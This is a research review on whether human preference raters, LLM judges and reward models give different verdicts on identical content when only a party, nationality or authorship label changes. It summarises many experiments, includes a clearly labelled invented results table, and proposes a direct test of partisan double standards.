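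So Republicans labelled the comments somewhat differently from the other two groups, but most of the disagreement had other causes. Even agreement between Democrats and independents was below 0.5. Each comment had only one rater from each party, so we can't tell how often two Democrats would have disagreed, which is the natural baseline for a partisan gap. Agreement between LGBTQ+ raters and others was 0.449, and Pofcher and colleagues concluded that politics mattered more than sexual orientation.

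Some of the disagreement may come from raters interpreting the same words differently. One commenter thanked someone for a story that highlighted "how messed up the treatment is for Trans people". The Republican rater called the comment negative and the other two called it positive. "Treatment" could mean how society treats trans people or the medical care they receive, and a rater's politics may affect which reading comes to mind first.

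When Pofcher and colleagues trained separate language models on labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents, the models disagreed in the same pattern on new comments. Agreement was 0.670 between the Democratic and independent models and about 0.57 between the Republican model and each of the others. A model can therefore learn the politics of the people who labelled its data, which matters for preference training.

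However, this experiment varied the rater's party, not the comments. To test for a double standard, the researchers would have had to attribute the same comment to a Democrat for some raters and to a Republican for others.

### Both parties see a left-leaning slant in AI models

Raters from opposing parties can also agree about a political text. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Dartmouth and Stanford. They asked 24 language models from eight companies 30 political questions, then had more than 10,000 Americans compare the answers in pairs and judge their slant, which produced 180,126 judgments.

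On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies, though Republicans perceived a stronger slant. If partisans simply saw every text as hostile to their own side, Democrats would have called the same answers right-leaning.

This is strong evidence about perceived slant but not much evidence about double standards, because the answers took positions on policies such as the death penalty and school vouchers, and no two answers differed only in a politician's party.

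The study shows that raters may reward something besides agreement with their own views. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less biased, rated their quality higher and were more willing to trust them. Hall warned that an answer people perceive as neutral isn't always factually correct. This also applies to misconduct, where an answer that refuses to say whether a senator did wrong may seem balanced even when the facts are clear.

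### Unstable ratings may leave more room for a party label

Raters don't always have a settled preference for a reward model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets of human feedback for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, which contains ratings of AI models' responses, 136 of 683 closely matching pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored the same response 63 and 85. In that response, an AI model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person.

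In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent half of the annotators also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators therefore flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests.

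Random errors would mostly have cancelled out, so it isn't safe to assume that a large pool of raters will average away its members' faults. But part of the link between inconsistency and leniency may come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

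They did not vary a politician's party, so any connection with partisan double standards is a hypothesis. It rests on research they review suggesting that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations are most noticeable at the time. A noticeable detail such as "Republican senator" may decide the matter for a rater who could go either way on private flights, but may hardly affect a rater with a firm view.

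The Bradley-Terry formula can illustrate how much a party label might affect a rater's choices. Suppose the Republican label adds 0.5 to a rater's preference for a response that condemns the senator. If the rater already prefers that response by 2, the label raises the chance of choosing it from 88% to 92%. If the rater has no preference, the label raises the chance from 50% to 62%, about three times as large a change.

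There is also reason to doubt the hypothesis, because a rater who clicks at random is very inconsistent but ignores the party label along with everything else. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of 44 large discrepancies on exact repeats to people having no real preference, and only 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. However, constructed preferences were more common for questions involving values, which include judgments of politicians. Annotators' ideology did little to predict how inconsistent they were, but this doesn't settle the matter, because liberals and conservatives could be equally inconsistent and still move in opposite directions when they see a party label.

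### The missing experiment

A direct test would recruit working preference raters and keep their usual pay, guidelines and software. The researchers would ask raters about their party in a separate survey some weeks earlier, so that the question doesn't reveal the test's purpose. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* recommends collecting demographic information about the people who label data for any task. In the same survey, the researchers should also ask raters outside the United States, who may have no American party, how warmly they feel towards Democrats and Republicans, since these feelings predicted the party effect in Phillips and colleagues' experiment.

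Each task would show a user's question about a politician's misconduct and two responses, one condemning the conduct and one excusing it. The question would state the facts and the politician's intent. A computer would randomly label the politician a Democrat or a Republican, or leave the party out, and would do the same in the question and both responses. Each rater would see each act only once, among ordinary tasks about cooking or programming. A few unlabelled tasks would appear twice, so that the researchers could test whether less consistent raters react more strongly to party.

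The invented results below show how often each group chooses the response that condemns the politician, with label effects in percentage points.

| Raters | Democratic politician | Republican politician | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 76% | −12 |
| Independents | 69% | 71% | −2 |
| Republicans | 72% | 66% | +6 |

Two quantities matter here. The co-partisan effect is how much more often partisans condemn an opponent than a member of their own party:

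co-partisan effect = (Republicans' label effect − Democrats' label effect) / 2 = (6 + 12) / 2 = 9 points

The net tilt is the label effect for the whole pool, with each group weighted by its share of the ratings. If Democrats supply 60% of the ratings, independents 15% and Republicans 25%, it is

net tilt = 0.60 × (−12) + 0.15 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = −6 points

This pool condemns Republicans 6 points more often than Democrats for the same acts. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and no independents would still have a tilt of −3, because the Democrats in this example have the stronger double standard. A developer needs the net tilt to know what a reward model will learn, while the co-partisan effect shows how much that tilt could change if the developer hired different raters.

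The experiment would not have to be large. If raters choose the condemning response about 70% of the time, roughly 1,800 comparisons from one party's raters, split equally between the two labels, would have an 80% chance of detecting a label effect of 6 percentage points. Detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 7,300. These figures assume the comparisons are independent, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. Lambert estimates that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more, so 1,800 comparisons from each party would cost about $3,600 to $36,000 or more, which is little for a company that already pays for such data.

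It would also help to ask raters whether each response is acceptable on its own, since a forced choice doesn't show when they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts this way, with three responses and three raters per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. In the senator experiment, this question could reveal a rater who accepts both verdicts on a Democrat but only the harsh one on a Republican.

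### Could simulated raters replace human ones?

A developer could try asking a language model to answer as a Democratic or Republican rater would, instead of hiring people. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*. They used five language models to repeat six published conjoint experiments, in 13 versions, on topics such as immigration, housing and political candidates. Each simulated participant had a real participant's demographic details and saw the same profiles.

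The simulated participants chose each value of an attribute, such as a candidate's gender, about as often as people did. They often got the direction of an attribute's effect right but did not reliably reproduce its size. The typical error was frequently above 5 percentage points, which is as large as the median effect in a set of well-known conjoint experiments. Simulated effects within subgroups were even less accurate, and none of the models reproduced individual participants' choices well. The results depended heavily on which model the researchers used.

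This is a serious problem for studying double standards, because the co-partisan effect is an interaction, a difference between two subgroups' reactions to a label. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) cites large replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in psychology experiments but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. A simulation could therefore correctly show that people condemn large frauds more than small ones and still be wrong about whether Republicans excuse other Republicans.

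Hung and colleagues chose affordable models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may do better. But the models they tested may have seen the published results in training, which would make them look better than they would on a new experiment.

In their own experiment, which included the newer GPT-5.2, Hoq and Weninger compared simulated participants with 522 real ones who rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. The real participants rated headlines that leaned towards their own side 0.50 points higher than those that leaned the other way. The gap was 0.43 for participants simulated by GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and close to zero for a small Llama model. GPT-5.2 came close to the human result, but a researcher without the human data would not have known which of the three models was most accurate. The headlines also differed in content, so a model that reproduces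 this gap might still fail to reproduce the effect of changing only a politician's party.

Some older evidence directly concerns judgments of AI models' answers. In May 2025, Harrison quoted Hall as saying that AI could not yet accurately predict how users would perceive political slant. For now, simulated raters are more useful for preparing the human experiment. Hung and colleagues suggest using them for pilot runs, which could identify acts that nearly everyone condemns. Researchers could then replace those acts before paying human raters.

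## Do LLM judges rate the same text or act differently by identity?

LLM judges often change their verdict on a text when only the name attached to it changes. Most of the evidence comes from studies that change who a statement or argument is attributed to. No published study appears to have asked an LLM judge to rate the same misconduct by a Democrat and a Republican. The closest studies vary party names on political texts, country names in accounts of war crimes, or the traits of defendants and job applicants.

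### Party names on statements about immigration

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated the Austrian experiment in which party names had changed how ten people coded statements on immigration. They gave the same 200 statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The human coders saw each statement once, while the models coded all five versions of every statement in separate calls. The researchers ran the whole task ten times and took the majority code.

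The Greens' name raised the share of positive codes by 13.9 percentage points, and the Freedom Party's name raised the share of negative codes by 17.2 points. The two centrist parties' names also affected the codes, although they had no significant effect on the human coders. The Social Democrats' name raised the share of positive codes by 6.7 points. The People's Party's name made the codes more negative, but this effect was significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements.

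These averages understate how much a name can change the reading of an ambiguous statement. In their earlier preprint, Vallejo Vera and Driggers also gave each statement its own starting point, as in their analysis of the human coders. There, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive code by about 46 percentage points, compared with 22 for the human coders. The coefficients imply a rise from about 14% to 60% for a typical statement. The 13.9-point figure is lower because it averages over all statements, including clear ones that get the same code whatever the party.

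The gap between 46 and 22 may exaggerate the difference between models and people, because a majority of ten runs contains less random error than one person's single answer, and random error makes a label look less influential. But the names also shifted the models' codes more consistently. When the Social Democrats' name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral codes to positive and none to negative, while human coders changed about as many to positive as to negative. If a statement already sounded negative, the Freedom Party's name led the models to code it as negative almost every time, and people to do so about 80% of the time.

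Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. With that instruction, the Greens' and Social Democrats' names shifted the codes towards positive even more than with the original prompt. A developer therefore can't assume that instructing a judge to disregard a senator's party will make it do so.

The effect depended on the subject. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test on 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues, and the codes did not differ systematically between parties. GPT-3.5 coded statements more negatively when they named any party, while GPT-4o coded them less negatively.

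This pattern suggests that when the models have learned where a party stands, they use its name as evidence of what a text means. As with the human coders, this is therefore not a double standard in judging acts. But it does show that a party name can strongly influence an LLM judge, and that the judge may be unable to ignore it when asked.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Newer models could even show an effect in the opposite direction. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models from three years of releases by giving them matched résumés from applicants of different races and asking whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. With 24,024 paired job postings per model, it found that the direction of the racial bias reversed between model generations.

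### Voting on the same motion under different party names

Coding a statement means deciding what it says. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, asked models for a verdict instead. They took 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, and had each model vote for or against them. The prompt either named no party or attributed the motion to one of the parties in that parliament, and the researchers tried every party in turn. Their measure for each party is

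party effect = % of motions supported with the party's name − % supported with no name

Models most consistently gave motions less support when the prompt named a conservative or far-right party, such as the PVV in the Netherlands or Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Some other models reacted to party names in general. Mistral 7B voted against more motions under nearly every Norwegian party's name, and a small DeepSeek model did the same for almost every Spanish party. Llama 2 tended to be more supportive when the prompt named a party. A researcher who compared only Vox with no party name would have mistaken the DeepSeek model's general reaction to party names for bias against the right.

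This is closer to a double standard than the Austrian result, because the models gave different verdicts on an identical proposal. However, the prompts included only the motion's demands, without the reasons that usually precede them. Chen and colleagues left these out to keep persuasive language from influencing the vote, but this also gave the models a reason to infer the motion's purpose from the party's name. For example, a request to review asylum procedures could be meant to loosen or tighten them. The models were also old or small, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

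### When the author doesn't fit the argument

Some current models react to an argument's political source even when given the full text. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarises a preregistered experiment in which five chat models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and one specialised evaluator rated the strength of six arguments from 0 to 1. The arguments were opposing pairs on three topics: AI policy in the United States, Germany's constitutional limit on public debt, and nuclear energy in Switzerland. Loi attributed the same text to different political sources in separate requests and collected 2,976 ratings.

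The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, which rated two arguments about AI policy under the names of CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group, and College Republicans.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.74 | 0.72 | +0.02 |

The source made a large difference to one argument's score and almost none to the other's. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives −0.30, an interaction contrast like the one for reward models. If the model simply trusted College Republicans more, both arguments would have scored higher under their name. Loi attributes the pattern to the model marking down an argument when its supposed author would be unlikely to make it.

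Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol had contrasts larger than 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o, the oldest chat model, stayed below 0.05 for every pair, so newer models were not steadier in this test. Loi notes that a small contrast doesn't prove that a model ignores sources.

Loi got the idea for this experiment from the written explanations in an earlier, exploratory set of conversations, where an unexpected author lowered one of Claude Sonnet 4's ratings and raised another. An argument for keeping Germany's debt limit was rated 0.65 with no source and 0.60 when it was attributed to Saskia Esken, a former co-leader of the Social Democrats. The explanation given was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's support for public investment. In another conversation, the rating of an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75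 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. This time the explanation was that the case must be strong if it had persuaded someone like him. Within each conversation, the attributions came one after another, and their order may have contributed to these differences.

Loi thinks judges can sometimes consider the source. If a reader can't check a claim, it is useful to know who is making it and what they stand to lose by making it. The mistake is to confuse the question in the prompt, whether the argument is strong, with whether this person would say this or whether the person is credible.

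The preregistered experiment had no unlabelled version, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the rating or College Republicans' name raised it. It also used only two arguments per topic, which is too few to establish whether judges are harder on the left or the right.

A larger experiment on nationality found a similar pattern. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the statement's author, producing 192,000 ratings. When the prompt didn't mention an author, agreement averaged more than 90% for every combination of writer and rater.

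Agreement fell in all four models when the author was described as "a person from China". The largest drop was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, where agreement fell by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. On international politics, agreement also fell by 14.2 points in Grok 2 and 2.6 points in o3-mini, while Mistral's 4.5-point drop was not statistically significant.

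DeepSeek Reasoner rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the Chinese government's position. Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from "a person from the USA", because it didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models adopt the view they expect from the author's country and judge the statement against it, rather than being hostile to Chinese people.

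The topics without a drop support this reading. There was no visible effect on environmental questions, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more (by 1.2 points) when the author was Chinese. However, ratings above 90% have much more room to fall than to rise, so anything that affects them will tend to lower the average. This can't fully explain the drop, because across all topics an American or French author did not lower agreement as much as a Chinese one.

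The same habit could affect how a judge responds to party labels in a way that a simple average would miss. Suppose a judge marks down a Republican's argument for gun control and a Democrat's argument against it. In a balanced set of arguments, the two penalties cancel and the average label effect is zero. A test on opinion articles therefore has to pair each party label with arguments for both sides and report each combination separately. Tests on misconduct, such as taking private flights at public expense, are less exposed to this problem because neither party is known for supporting it.

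### The same attack by a different country

*Poli-Bias* is closer to the senator's flight because its prompts describe acts. It uses 61 invented scenarios of war crimes, genocide, aggression and other breaches of international law. Each scenario has two versions, which swap the attacking country and the country attacked but keep the same places, dates and events. Seven open-weight models classified the act under international law, rated its severity and argued the case for each side.

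An LLM judge then compared the two answers in each of 5,600 pairs. It scored differences in wording, perceived severity, depth of argument, legal standards and attribution of responsibility from 0 to 3 each, for a total between 0 (equal treatment) and 15. Because any two long answers will differ somewhat, the researchers compared pairs of countries in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, with control pairs that were either fictional or had no recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

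All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The difference ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B. On average, it was largest for wording, followed by responsibility and severity. Swapping the countries changed the answers more than rewording only the first sentence of the prompt did, by 1.24 points for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls.

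Part of the difference arose because a model analysed the scenario for one country but not the other. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% of the pairs in conflict or tension, for example by calling the events factually wrong. Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14.2% of these pairs, and the other models in at most 2.8%. Excluding pairs that contained a refusal lowered Qwen3.5-122B's score from 4.96 to 3.56, and excluding those that contained a rejected premise lowered it to 3.27. Its score on the controls was about 2.85, so one-sided rejections may explain most of its extra unevenness, although the same exclusions could lower the control score too. The contribution varies too much between models for an overall share to be meaningful.

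Refusals can also make a model look fair. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score for countries in conflict or tension, at 2.87, partly because it often refused both versions. A judge that declines to rate either senator's flight would also pass a label-swap test, so researchers should report how often the judge answers.

Giving different answers about the same attack is a double standard if the country's identity is legally irrelevant, and the prompts were written to make it irrelevant. But the answers could also differ for two other reasons. Swapping the attacker also swaps the victim, as in some of the experiments on American partisans, so a model may be reacting to either. A model may also find one version less believable. Telling the models to accept the premise lowered the scores for both Qwen models and for MiniMax-M2.7, which suggests that believability played a part.

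The user's identity mattered less here than in tests of party politics. When the prompt gave the user's nationality, the models favoured the user's country only slightly on net, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel found large shifts when a prompt described the user as a conservative Republican.

### Does an LLM judge have a side of its own?

Telling an LLM judge that a piece of work is its own is enough to produce an effect similar to human partisans' favouring of their own party. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested ten recent models. Each model repeatedly picked 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, so there was no writing style to recognise. The models then rated these selections on a 7-point scale. The prompt described each selection either as the judge's own or as the work of "another language model", and the description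 was false half the time.

Selections scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called them the judge's own. Who had actually made them had almost no effect (0.02 points). The judges also rated the selections without labels, which separates favouring their own work from penalising others' work, as the unlabelled offender does in the experiments on people. Six of the ten judges did both. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave higher scores to work labelled as their own but didn't reliably lower scores for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 lowered scores for work labelled as another model's by 0.34 points but didn't reliably raise scores for work labelled as its own. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels.

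The effect was smaller when the same judges reviewed research proposals on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24 but lowered feasibility by 0.12, so it didn't make judges more generous on every measure. Party labels could also have mixed effects. A judge might rate one party's senator as more competent but less honest, and a single overall score would hide both differences.

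These results show that a label with no bearing on the quality of the work can influence recent LLM judges. The label was authorship, which isn't a political identity, so none of this is a partisan double standard.

A prompt can also assign a judge a political side. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors whose ideology ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The jurors decided 500 invented criminal cases. Each case had two alternative defendants and was judged with and without a statement from the defendant, for 432,000 decisions in total. The jurors were generally more lenient on defendants whose background matched their own politics, and harsher on those whose background was more likely to win sympathy from the other side.

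The models were following a role, so the result doesn't show which defendants they would favour without one. The backgrounds also described much more than politics. But the result suggests that models have learned how partisan jurors behave and can reproduce that behaviour. Prompting a judge model to answer as a typical conservative or liberal voter might therefore introduce a double standard along with the intended opinions.

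### Scores that follow the judge's beliefs

A judge can also favour one side's texts when they carry no label. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 27,756 persuasive arguments on matters of opinion, harmful ideas and misinformation, controlling which side each argument took. They asked LLM judges to rate how persuasive the arguments were. A bare assertion that matched a model's beliefs from training scored higher than a well-crafted argument against them, even when the judges were told to rate only the rhetoric. The researchers found similar behaviour when models graded essays and debates.

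This is political slant when the beliefs are political, and hiding the bylines of opinion articles would not remove it.

Hiding bylines may not fully remove a double standard either, because a judge can guess the author's side from the text. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared how people and language models labelled the ideology of political news articles. On partisan topics, the models agreed with people about which attitudes pointed left or right. But models not trained for the task overstated how strongly an article's attitude towards a topic indicated its ideology, and fine-tuning reduced this error without eliminating it. A judge that makes this error could assume a Republican wrote an unsigned article favouring tax cuts and rate it accordingly, though the study didn't test whether such guesses affect ratings of quality.

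Zahraei and colleagues also used a method similar to a label swap, in which judges rated pairs of claims that differed only in their subject. They found biases that the models would refuse to state if asked directly. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found a similar discrepancy in choices between immigration applicants. In an interview, GPT-3.5 said that choosing an applicant because of their gender would be discrimination. In the experiment, it was 16.8% less likely to choose a man than an otherwise identical woman, and GPT-4 was 25.5% less likely. These are old models, but the discrepancy is a good reason to test a judge's verdicts instead of asking whether it treats both parties equally.

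### Sentencing, and what is missing for party

The largest experiment on sentencing shows how a direct test of party labels could work. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue et al., 2025) started with 1,100 Chinese court judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education. This produced 177,100 versions, and 16 models chose sentences for them. The main analysis compared prison terms for different versions of the same case. The researchers excluded crimes for which the changed fact was legally relevant. For example, they did not test the effect of occupation in bribery cases, where holding public office can be part of the offence.

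All the models showed bias, and it was stronger for demographic traits than for other facts. Larger and newer models were not significantly fairer. When the sentences the models imposed changed more often, the changes tended to be less consistent in direction, so there was less systematic bias. Counting how many verdicts change when a senator's party changes would therefore be a poor measure of a double standard, because a judge that answers almost at random would look worse than one that is reliably two points harsher on Republicans.

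Huff and Lucas's finding about terrorism is the only one covered so far that compares how language models judge acts by left- and right-wing perpetrators. Whether an attack counts as terrorism depends partly on its motive, so a perpetrator's politics can be evidence about the right answer. It would be much harder to justify rating a senator's deliberate misuse of $20,000 differently depending on the senator's politics.

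The table shows how far each result meets the definition of a partisan double standard.

| Study | Identity swapped | What the models judged | Models | Main effect | Partisan double standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallejo Vera and Driggers | Party of the author | Whether a statement favours immigration | 4, from 2024 or earlier | Greens: +13.9 points positive. Freedom Party: +17.2 points negative | No. Party is evidence of meaning |
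| Chen and colleagues | Party behind a motion | Whether to vote for it | 10, mostly small | Less support under right-wing names in most models | Possibly, but about proposals, and the name may replace missing reasons |
| Loi | Political source of an argument | Strength of the argument | 6, including GPT-6 Sol | A gap of 0.28 on one argument and 0.02 on another (scale 0 to 1) | Similar, but about arguments, with no consistent side |
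| Germani and Spitale | Nationality of the author | Agreement with a statement | 4 | Chinese author: −24.4 points on international politics (DeepSeek) | No. Nationality, and statements instead of acts |
| *Poli-Bias* | Attacking and attacked country | Breaches of international law | 7 | 0.50 to 2.11 points above controls (scale 0 to 15) | A likely double standard about countries, not parties |
| *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* | The judge or another model as author | Selections of story elements | 10 | +0.43 for the judge's own (7-point scale) | No. Authorship |
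| Wu | Background of the defendant | Criminal verdicts | 20, with assigned ideologies | Harsher on the opposite background | No. The models played a partisan role |
| Zahraei and colleagues | None in the main test | Persuasiveness | Several | Higher scores for arguments that match the model's beliefs | No. Slant |
| Hu and colleagues | Traits such as sex and ethnicity | Prison sentences | 16 | Bias in all models, more for demographic traits | No. Mainly demographic bias |
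| Gao and colleagues | Race of the applicant | Invitations to a phone interview | 14 | Direction reversed between generations | No. Race |
| *Digital Gatekeepers* | Sex and country of the applicant | Immigration applications | 2, both old | Men 16.8% and 25.5% less likely to be chosen | No. Sex |

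## Do reward models score the same response differently by identity?

The earliest political research on reward models measured slant rather than double standards. For *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair matched on topic and similar in style and length. They then scored every statement with three open reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements higher rewards on average. The largest model favored them most, but the models also had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

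The lean varied by topic. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall gap between right- and left-leaning statements, plus an adjustment for each topic; the sum of the two is the gap for that topic. Right-leaning statements scored about 1.37 points lower than left-leaning ones on climate change (−0.516 − 0.855) and 0.125 points higher on taxation (−0.516 + 0.641). The two numbers in the taxation sum have standard errors of 0.14 and 0.18, so the true gap on taxation could be close to zero.

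Raters' choices reflect many aims at once, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truth. To isolate truth, Fulay and colleagues trained their own reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, and used four datasets of facts, from school science to Wikipedia entries. They first removed the political content they could find, at most about 2% of any dataset. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

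Style could explain this if, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations. But a simple model that used only short sequences of words showed a similar lean on just one of the four datasets. Pythia may also have leaned left already, and because all 12 reward models started from that family, they are not independent pieces of evidence. However, the researchers cite earlier work by Santurkar and others in which language models tended to lean right before fine-tuning, and they leave the cause open.

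None of this shows a double standard, because the two statements in a pair make different claims. One may score higher because it has better evidence behind it, is better worded or matches the reward model's political bias. On climate change, for example, a left-leaning statement may score higher partly because it agrees with climate science.

### Whose survey answers earn the highest rewards?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, measured slant by comparing reward models with people. Seven open reward models scored each possible answer to 493 questions from Pew Research opinion surveys. Elle converted each question's scores into percentages, treated them as the shares of a population choosing each answer, and compared them with the real answers of 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people much better than others, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. The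 average rank correlation between two models was 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across party groups.

The best-matched groups included Southerners, people with less formal education, people with incomes below $30,000 and people who gave their party as "Other". These are not the groups that a simple left lean would predict. People at the ideological extremes matched worse.

The conversion to percentages may explain part of this. If four answers have rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the percentages are 29, 26, 24 and 21. This nearly even split looks like a group of people who disagree, whichever way the reward model leans. Strong liberals mostly agree with one another, as do strong conservatives, so neither group would match it well. UltraRM, one of the seven, was also the largest of the three reward models that leaned left in Fulay and colleagues' test, so the choice of measure can change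 which way a reward model appears to lean.

### The same response with a different author

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, came closer to a label swap. They made two copies of a response and added a self-description to the start of each, such as "I am a woman." and "I am a man." They used the reward model to compare the copies as answers to the same question. Any constant the model adds to every response to that question cancels out, so the comparison is meaningful. The self-description identifies the writer of the response, and the text is usually advice, so this does not test how reward models judge misconduct.

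The researchers built their main example, a reward model, from Llama 2 7B and trained it on votes for comments in a Reddit legal advice forum. It preferred the "woman" copy to the "man" copy in 90% of cases, and to a copy with no self-description in 99%. It preferred the "I am black" copy to the "I am white" copy in 79%.

These percentages show how consistent the preference is, not how strong, because even a tiny preference can decide every comparison between otherwise identical texts. A second test by Kumar and colleagues shows more about strength. They added the self-descriptions to two different comments, one of which had received more votes. Without self-descriptions, the reward model picked the more popular comment 79% of the time. Its accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when the more popular comment began "I am a man" and the other began "I am a woman", and by 10 points when they began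 "I am white" and "I am black", so content still decided most comparisons. On a human resources forum, however, the same gender combination lowered accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

Which identity the reward models preferred depended on their training data. Those trained on any of four Reddit forums preferred "woman" to "man" and generally preferred "black" to "white". Those trained on an Anthropic dataset of responses written by a language model generally preferred no self-description, and tended to prefer "white" to "black". The effect of a label in one reward model therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

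In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in reward models for images. Each model they tested consistently favoured certain groups when images differed mainly in race or gender.

### The same response under a different prompt

Demir and colleagues put the identity in the prompt, which is where a senator's party would usually appear. They used only their prompt pairs in which race or gender was irrelevant to the answer. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The researchers kept only responses that fit the other prompt without changes to racial or gendered words, so that they could score the same text under both. They used one open reward model, made by Skywork.

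In the table, a positive difference means a higher reward under the white or male prompt.

| Swap in the prompt | Average difference | Higher under the white or male prompt | Difference for responses written for the white or male prompt | Difference for responses written for the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.243 | 69.0% | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.236 | 73.8% | +0.379 | +0.088 |

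The apparent preference for white people and men in the first two columns of figures may only reflect a constant offset. Adding about 0.24 to every reward under the white or male prompt would produce these averages and make most of the differences positive without changing which responses the reward model prefers.

The constant seems to favour the same groups across many prompts. This makes no difference when an algorithm only compares responses to the same prompt, as the one in this experiment did. It could matter if a developer compared raw rewards across prompts. For example, discarding every training conversation with a reward below some threshold would remove more of the conversations that mention Black people or women.

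The last two columns contain information that a constant can't explain. Let a be a typical response written for the white prompt (W) and b a typical response written for the Black prompt (B). The interaction contrast is

[r(W, a) − r(W, b)] − [r(B, a) − r(B, b)] = 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178

The constants cancel, so the reward model ranks the two kinds of response differently depending on the race in the prompt. For gender, the contrast is 0.379 − 0.088 = 0.291. Demir and colleagues halve the race and gender contrasts to calculate the bonus a response gets under the prompt it was written for, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

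These effects are small. If responses a and b were otherwise equally good, the Bradley-Terry formula would give response a about a 52% chance of winning under the white prompt and 48% under the Black one. For gender, the chances would be 54% and 46%. But race and gender shouldn't matter for these prompts, and the responses contained no racial or gendered wording that the swap would change. The scores must therefore depend on something subtler, such as the kind of advice or the tone.

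The partisan equivalent would be a reward model that prefers a harsh response when the senator is a Republican and a lenient one when the senator is a Democrat.

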